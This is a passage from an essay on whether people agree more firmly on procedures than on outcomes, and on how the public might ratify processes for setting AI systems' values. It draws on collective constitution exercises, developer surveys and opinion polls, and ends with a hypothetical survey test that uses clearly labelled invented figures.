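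But the comparison isn't fair, because the questions about procedure were general, while the questions about rights asked people to think of a group they couldn't stand. People also support rights more when the questions are general. In a 1987 Canadian survey that Klosko also cites, 61 percent would let "members of extreme political groups" hold public rallies, but only 32 percent would let the group they most disliked do so.

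One of the specific questions asked whether members of the least-liked group should be able to run for public office. This is a question about procedure, because who may stand is an important part of democratic elections. Between 16 and 27 percent said yes, fewer than would allow the speech or the rally. When the question was this specific, agreement on procedure was no deeper than agreement on rights.

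Cohen argues, against Hampshire, that people can't agree on procedure without also agreeing on some matters of substance. He imagines a religiously divided country where everyone accepts democratic procedures and the majority then uses them to make Sunday worship compulsory. Everybody can still vote and campaign for repeal. But people whose faith requires them to worship on another day could hardly have agreed to a procedure that might do this to them. They would first have wanted a guarantee of religious freedom, which is an agreement about substance. Similarly, a resident whose house stands on the route may accept a referendum only if the town has already promised compensation.

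Hampshire's defenders can reply that people put up with decisions they think are badly wrong, as long as they had a fair chance to argue against them. Cohen agrees, but says this shows only that fair procedure is one important value among several. He argues that if people with different moralities can agree on democratic procedure, they can also agree on some matters of substance, such as freedom of conscience. His argument is about what people could consistently accept. Prothro and Grigg found that many people don't apply their principles to particular cases, so the agreement Cohen describes may be possible but not yet exist.

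A fair comparison would test the same people's views on procedure and policy in the same way. The two questions should be equally specific. A procedure question about "a fair and open process" should be paired with a policy question about "whatever is best for the town", which would probably be just as popular, and a policy question about whether to build the road should be paired with a procedure question about who decides. The interviewer would reword both questions, and ask both again a year later. Residents would also have to imagine their preferred procedure producing a decision against them, and their preferred policy disadvantaging them, for example by putting the road past their own garden.

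Schimpf and colleagues' German panel allows a rough comparison of how stable these views are over time, and fewer people changed their views on procedure than on the economy. But the economy itself changed a good deal between 2017 and 2021, so people had better reasons to change their minds about it.

The two neighbours need to know whether the one who wants the riverbank would put up with a road that voters approved in a referendum, and whether the one who wants the road would put up with a vote against it. Both can say yes even if they agree on very little else about procedure, and even if people's views on procedure are not generally firmer than their views on outcomes.

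## Asking the public to ratify a process for setting AI values

The two neighbours have a council that has dealt with roads for years, but people who disagree about how an AI system should behave have no such body. One person wants a chatbot to say which side of a political dispute has the better arguments, another wants it to stay neutral, and at present the company that trains the chatbot decides. An AI value-setting process is a procedure for deciding which values or rules developers train a system to follow. If the public ratified such a process, meaning that they approved it in a way that gave it authority, whoever lost the argument would have some reason to accept the result.

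### Gabriel's proposal

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that developers should not try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth about morality. Even if one did, its supporters could not prove it to everybody else, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He would look instead for a fair way to choose principles, and he describes three candidates:

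- Developers could use principles that people with different outlooks already share, such as basic human rights.
- They could ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or their place in society, a thought experiment that Rawls called the veil of ignorance.
- People could settle the principles through voting and discussion.

Choosing AI values by vote requires people to approve the procedure in advance, because those who lose will have rejected the winning principles, and the procedure may be all they and the winners agree on. Human rights and the veil of ignorance don't require this approval, since the first relies on agreement about the principles themselves and the second on what people would agree to.

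Gabriel thinks that voting can also show that people have "actively endorsed" the principles. He suspects that AI systems which make decisions on a national or international scale may need this endorsement, though less powerful ones may not. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which he co-wrote, also calls for principles that people actively endorse and that come from a fair process of social deliberation. Active endorsement is closer to endorsement on reflection than to unexamined acceptance, so a quick "agree" in a survey would not be enough.

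He knows that people can agree on words without agreeing on what they mean. He notes that one review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they converged on principles such as transparency and fairness but differed substantially on what these meant. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly reports that nearly everyone wants AI to be truthful but that people understand truthfulness in different ways. It recommends a fairer and more participatory procedure as part of the solution.

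Gabriel defines a procedurally fair process as one that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, and a worldwide referendum and an impartial panel of experts might both qualify. He asks how people should vote, in what forum, and whether individuals or states should be represented, and he concedes that this could lead to a regress, with people needing a procedure for choosing the procedure. He suggests comparing the proposals in public debate and building support for those that do best. That may work, but people with different outlooks, among the four that Landwehr and Steiner found in Germany, could easily disagree about which proposal had done best.

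### What developers have asked the public

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that developers train a model to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. The 1,002 participants resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers had screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable suggestions, 275 statements remained.

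The researchers then had to decide what counted as public agreement. Their software sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns. For each statement, they multiplied the shares of the two groups that agreed. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at about 0.72.

This rule can treat equally popular statements differently. Suppose that 87 percent of participants agree with each of two statements. One has 87 percent support in both groups, so it scores 0.76 (0.87 × 0.87) and goes into the constitution. The other has 95 percent support in the larger group, which contains two-thirds of the participants, and 71 percent in the smaller one, so it scores 0.67 (0.95 × 0.71) and is left out.

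*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the scoring protects the smaller group from being outvoted. Someone who believes the majority should always prevail might object. Huang and colleagues don't describe any vote on the scoring rule or on whether the whole exercise was an acceptable way to decide.

Anthropic trained one research model on the public's constitution and another on its own constitution. The first showed less social bias and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics, so a developer can turn public input into a working model. But Huang and colleagues write that they do not take lightly the responsibility of "potentially invoking democratic legitimacy", and that their method does not cover how AI companies make organisational or governance decisions.

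Participants mostly agreed with one another, which Huang and colleagues consider a good sign for the legitimacy of such efforts. But the researchers point out that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi 2026) argues that this problem is general, because broad principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case. So a public that ratifies a process for writing principles still needs to know who will interpret them.

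OpenAI showed people examples of behaviour instead. It had already run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. For the larger exercise in *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited just over 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and could read English. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best answer, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices.

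To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had an AI model apply the Spec to the same responses. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy.

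Participants judged individual responses and did not review the Spec itself, so that 80 percent does not measure public approval of the Spec or of OpenAI's right to write it. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, and it does not report asking whether they approved of the process. It acknowledges several of these limits, noting that participants did not have to weigh one principle against another and that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy".

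Developers have continued to collect public input. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company is still investing in collective alignment. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab holds an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users, and more companies were due to join the 2026 round. The lab presents the forum as a way to understand public attitudes, which is a more modest aim than ratification. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists staff and several Claude models as authors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers, with no mention of a public vote in the author list or acknowledgements.

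### Who people think should be in charge

Pollsters have asked people more directly who should be in charge of AI, but usually about who should regulate or run it and seldom about who should choose its values. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults. Seventy-eight percent rated the importance of having a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems at least six out of ten, including 48 percent who rated it ten. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above".

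Sargent and colleagues take this to mean that many Americans have not yet formed a preference. They may be right, but someone who had thought hard about every option and distrusted them all would have given the same answer. More than half of the people who chose an option picked a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. Partnerships may be popular partly because they spare people from choosing between the partners.

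Opinion also looks more settled when people can approve of several bodies at once. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 54 percent of American voters thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, 51 percent thought the federal government should, and 39 percent thought the states should. In another Fox News poll, voters had to choose a single overseer, and 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The questions were not identical, but the contrast between two majorities in the first poll and none in the second resembles what Bengtsson found in Finland.

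Eight in ten voters in the second poll wanted the country to develop AI carefully, even though they could not agree on an overseer. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 also found strong opinions about the pace of AI. These are policy preferences, and a person can be certain that AI is moving too fast but have no idea who should decide how fast it develops.

*AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Fathom, reports that 71 percent of Americans surveyed trusted independent experts on AI, 61 percent trusted tech companies and 51 percent trusted federal agencies. Only 43 percent considered community input in AI decisions very important. Fathom sums up the public's attitude to community input and similar ideas as "yes in principle, not my priority". This is a problem for any plan that needs the public to take part, though people who rank community input low may still object if a company leaves it out.

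The largest of these studies suggests that people care more about what the rules are for than about who makes them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or tech companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first. The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. Even the less popular versions scored above the midpoint when people rated them separately.

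Preferences about the other two features differed by country. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government to companies, while Brazilians slightly preferred companies. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, while those in most of the other countries preferred international regulation. A developer that asked the whole world to ratify a process could therefore get high overall approval even if most people in one country disapproved. Someone would have to decide beforehand whether such a country's disapproval mattered, which is a practical version of Gabriel's question about individuals and states.

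The Collective Intelligence Project runs a series of international surveys called Global Dialogues, whose users include Meta and the AI company Cohere, according to its *Democracy and AI*. In the ninth round, 1,103 people in 69 countries said how they would most like their community to make decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 49.7 percent wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided, 8.4 percent wanted another person to decide for them, and 3.7 percent wanted an AI to decide for them.

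These answers do not fit the view that people would rather leave politics to others. But most people would find it hard to turn down an option that offers both control and help, and answering a survey takes far less effort than making community decisions. The participants had also signed up to an online survey platform, and two-thirds were under 35.

A different question gives better evidence of intrinsic support. In response, 65.8 percent said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it made more accurate decisions than people. Those people were giving up a better result because they cared about who decides. They might feel differently about a real decision that affected them, but their answer is hard to explain as a wish to get the outcome they prefer.

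### Ideas of democracy and support for AI in government

A process for setting AI's values might use AI, as OpenAI's did, and people's ideas about democracy could affect whether they accept that. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, surveyed 1,115 Germans before the release of ChatGPT. He asked about six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to making decisions in place of politicians. Support was above the midpoint of the scale only for routine paperwork.

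König avoided the stealth items because they mix views about process with discontent about politicians, and he wanted to measure the two separately. He wrote new questions about five conceptions of democracy and compared the answers with support for letting AI replace politicians, either by making their decisions or by standing for election.

| Conception | Main idea | Support for AI in politicians' place |
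|---|---|---|
| Liberal | People hold competing views and keep challenging decisions | Lower |
| Populist | Politics carries out the people's one true will | Lower |
| Technocratic | Experts work out the best decision | No clear link |
| Post-democratic | Professional politicians govern without bothering citizens | Higher |
| Majoritarian-relativist | Government gives people whatever they currently want | Higher |

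The post-democratic conception is the closest to stealth democracy, so people who want government to work out of sight may be somewhat more open to machines that govern. More surprisingly, people who wanted experts to decide were no keener on AI than anyone else. König suggests they have human experts in mind. Discontent with politics also made little difference.

When AI would only handle paperwork or help politicians decide, the best predictor of people's support was how much they liked AI in general, and their ideas about democracy hardly mattered. If the same is true of setting AI's values, many people would approve of a process like OpenAI's because they like the technology, and they might stop approving after a bad experience with a chatbot.

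König also gives an example of how much wording can matter. A 2021 poll by IE University suggested that about half of Europeans would replace members of parliament with AI. But the poll asked whether people wanted fewer members of parliament, with an AI getting the seats, and many people might agree because they want a smaller parliament. When König asked Germans whether AI should take decisions for politicians, support was very low. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* cautions that results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, and König's example makes this easy to believe.

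### Testing a vote of approval

Suppose a developer proposes that an assembly of 200 citizens, chosen by lot, should write the rules for how its chatbot handles political questions. The developer promises to adopt the rules, and an independent panel will settle disputes about what they mean. A survey question about the proposal should include all of these details.

The developer asks 1,000 people, and 800 approve. It then applies the five tests to those 800 and drops anyone who fails. All the numbers in this table are invented.

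| Stage | What people face | Still approve |
|---|---|---|
| First question | "The assembly should write these rules" | 800 |
| Opposite wording | "The assembly should not write these rules" | 660 |
| Forced choice | The assembly, a panel of experts, the legislature, a vote of all users, or the company | 310 |
| Unwelcome result | The assembly adopts a rule they oppose | 210 |
| Later repeat | The same questions a year later | 170 |
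| Discussion | A weekend of balanced briefings and small-group discussion | 140 |

The 80 percent has shrunk to 14 percent, but not everyone who dropped out was against the assembly.

The 140 people who failed the opposite-wording test had agreed with both the statement and its negative version. The interviewer should present the two well apart in the interview and start with the negative version for a random half of the sample, in case the order affects the answers.

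The forced choice removed 350 people who preferred another procedure. Some of them may still accept the assembly, so the interviewer should also ask which of the five procedures people would refuse. Suppose 250 of the 350 would accept the assembly. If they did as well on the remaining tests as the people who ranked it first, about 250 of the original 1,000 would still approve at the end, or 25 percent. This is the better figure for ratification because ratification requires only acceptance.

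To test how people respond to an unwelcome result, the interviewer first asks each person whether the chatbot should say which side of a political dispute has the better arguments, then asks them to imagine that the assembly has decided the opposite. People may overestimate how readily they would accept losing, given how the losers of real referendums reacted in Brummel's surveys. The developer would learn more by letting the assembly actually decide one rule and then surveying the people who dislike it.

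The repeat is also more useful if people can use the retrained chatbot during the year, because Gabriel wants them to go on endorsing principles after seeing them in practice. The Collective Intelligence Project planned to add panels to its Global Dialogues in 2026, and such surveys could follow the same people through the trial.

Discussion can win people over as well as put them off. The table follows only the people who approved at the start, so it can't show whether any of the 200 others changed their minds. The developer should invite those 200 to the discussion too, and question a similar group who don't take part, to see how many people would have changed their answers without it.

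Some of the shrinkage would happen even if everyone's views were firm. If misreadings and slips wrongly eliminated one in ten firm supporters at each test, support would fall from 80 percent to 47 percent after five tests (0.80 × 0.9⁵). The final figure is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, most obviously with support for the arrangement that the assembly would replace. If 60 percent at first approved of letting the company write the rules, and only 3 percent still did after the same tests, the assembly's 14 percent would compare well.

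### Whether any institution could pass

The strongest reason to doubt these tests is that few existing institutions would do well on them. Rauh and colleagues' respondents put a vote in parliament last, and no country checks whether its citizens would still choose their legislature after a weekend of discussion. If a new process had to pass tests that parliaments would fail, developers would keep writing the rules themselves, which the public has not ratified either.

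This is a good argument against requiring the tests before trying anything new, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the 80 percent. A parliament's authority rests on law, elections and the kind of goodwill that Easton described, and a new assembly would start without any of them. If the developer says that the assembly has authority because the public approved it in a survey, it matters a lot whether people meant what they told the interviewer.

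A developer could also begin without claiming a mandate. It could let the assembly write a few rules for two years, publish any decision to overrule it, and promise to end the arrangement unless the public renews it. After two years, the assembly would have decided against some people on issues they cared about. The developer could ask those people whether the assembly should write the next set of rules. If a majority said yes, that would be better evidence of support for the process than the original 80 percent.
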